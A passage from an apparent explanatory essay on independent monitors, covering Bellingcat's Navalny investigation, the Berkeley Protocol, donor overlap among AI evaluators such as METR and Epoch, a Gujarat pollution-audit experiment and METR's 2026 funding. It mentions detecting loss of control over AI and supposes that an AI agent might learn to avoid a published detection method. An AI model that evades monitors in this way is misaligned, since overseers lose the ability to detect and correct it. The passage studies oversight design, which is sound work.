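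Published methods are a better remedy than lawsuits, since they let critics find an error before it does much harm. Lewis and Eveleth could correct their date for when work began at Yumen because older images were available for comparison. A monitor's record of corrections is also informative, though a long one may mean either that the monitor makes many mistakes or that it is willing to admit them.

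Privacy is harder to protect, because a monitor may need to identify people to prove its case. When Bellingcat and its partners investigated the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, they bought telephone and travel records on Russia's black market in personal data. The records helped to identify the security officers who had followed him. They were not open-source intelligence in the usual sense, because selling them was illegal. Bellingcat defended the purchases by arguing that Russia would never investigate its own officers. That argument justifies a narrow exception for serious crimes by a state, although stalkers could use the same market.

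The Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley and the United Nations human rights office released the Berkeley Protocol in 2020 to set standards for open-source investigations. Under the protocol, investigators should collect no more personal data than they need and consider the safety of the people they identify. They should verify the source and content of each item, record where and when they captured it, and log who has handled the file. They should also calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A court can then check whether a video is the one the investigator originally found.

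The protocol is voluntary and was written mainly for investigations of human rights abuses and war crimes. An analyst of missile silos or AI data centers could adopt most of its rules on evidence, but they offer little help with testing a model whose answers may vary each time. The rules also provide no basis for deciding which subjects deserve a monitor's attention.

A monitor's choice of subject often reflects its donors or its social circle. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that philanthropists concerned with AI safety share particular assumptions about the danger and are concentrated in the United States and Britain. Monitors that depend on them may pay more attention to a future loss of control over AI than to, for example, faulty welfare decisions in a poor country. The usual answer to this problem is competition between monitors, which worked in the case of Karber's estimate of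 3,000 Chinese warheads. It works less well when the competitors have the same backers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences support both METR and Epoch, and Coefficient has supported both Epoch and Apollo. These groups can still catch each other's arithmetic errors, but they may all neglect the same subject.

Hostile states can use published findings too. A government that reads how analysts found its silos can hide the next ones better, and an AI agent might learn to avoid a known detection method. Bollinger and colleagues therefore suggest publishing the general approach and sharing detailed signs only with trusted practitioners, but then the public cannot check the full method for errors. States can also pose as monitors, as Russia did with its fake think tank in Latin America. Disclosure of funding helps expose such impostors and is little burden to an honest monitor.

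### Whether outside money matters most

Bollinger and colleagues say sustained funding from outside the AI industry is the most effective structural change available for detecting a loss of control. They suggest about $50 million over the first two or three years for an international monitoring body. They would let it accept free computing and model access from AI companies under strict agreements, and would limit how much any single donor or region could contribute. They also warn that company money can reach a monitor through intermediary foundations.

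Their argument is plausible, but they do not compare money with other remedies, such as a legal right to see company logs. Their analysis suggests that access may matter more than money, because outsiders will probably need regulation to get the most revealing data.

An experiment in Gujarat, India, gives better evidence about who should pay monitors. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely certify that a factory met the legal limit, and that the factories they audited polluted less.

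The Gujarat study supports paying auditors independently, but the economists changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much independent payment mattered by itself. Existing rules also gave the auditors access to the factories, a right that AI evaluators often lack.

For the Yale lab, money was clearly the main obstacle, since satellite images were available and the staff knew how to use them. METR's situation is different. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main areas of work could make excellent use of around $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, more than Bollinger and colleagues proposed for an entire international body.

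METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment of the four companies in late 2026, which would help test whether the extra money has strengthened its position. If companies can no longer leave silently and METR challenges more of their redactions, the money may have helped, though political pressure after the Hugging Face attack could have had the same effect. If the terms stay the same, METR probably lacked bargaining power more than money.
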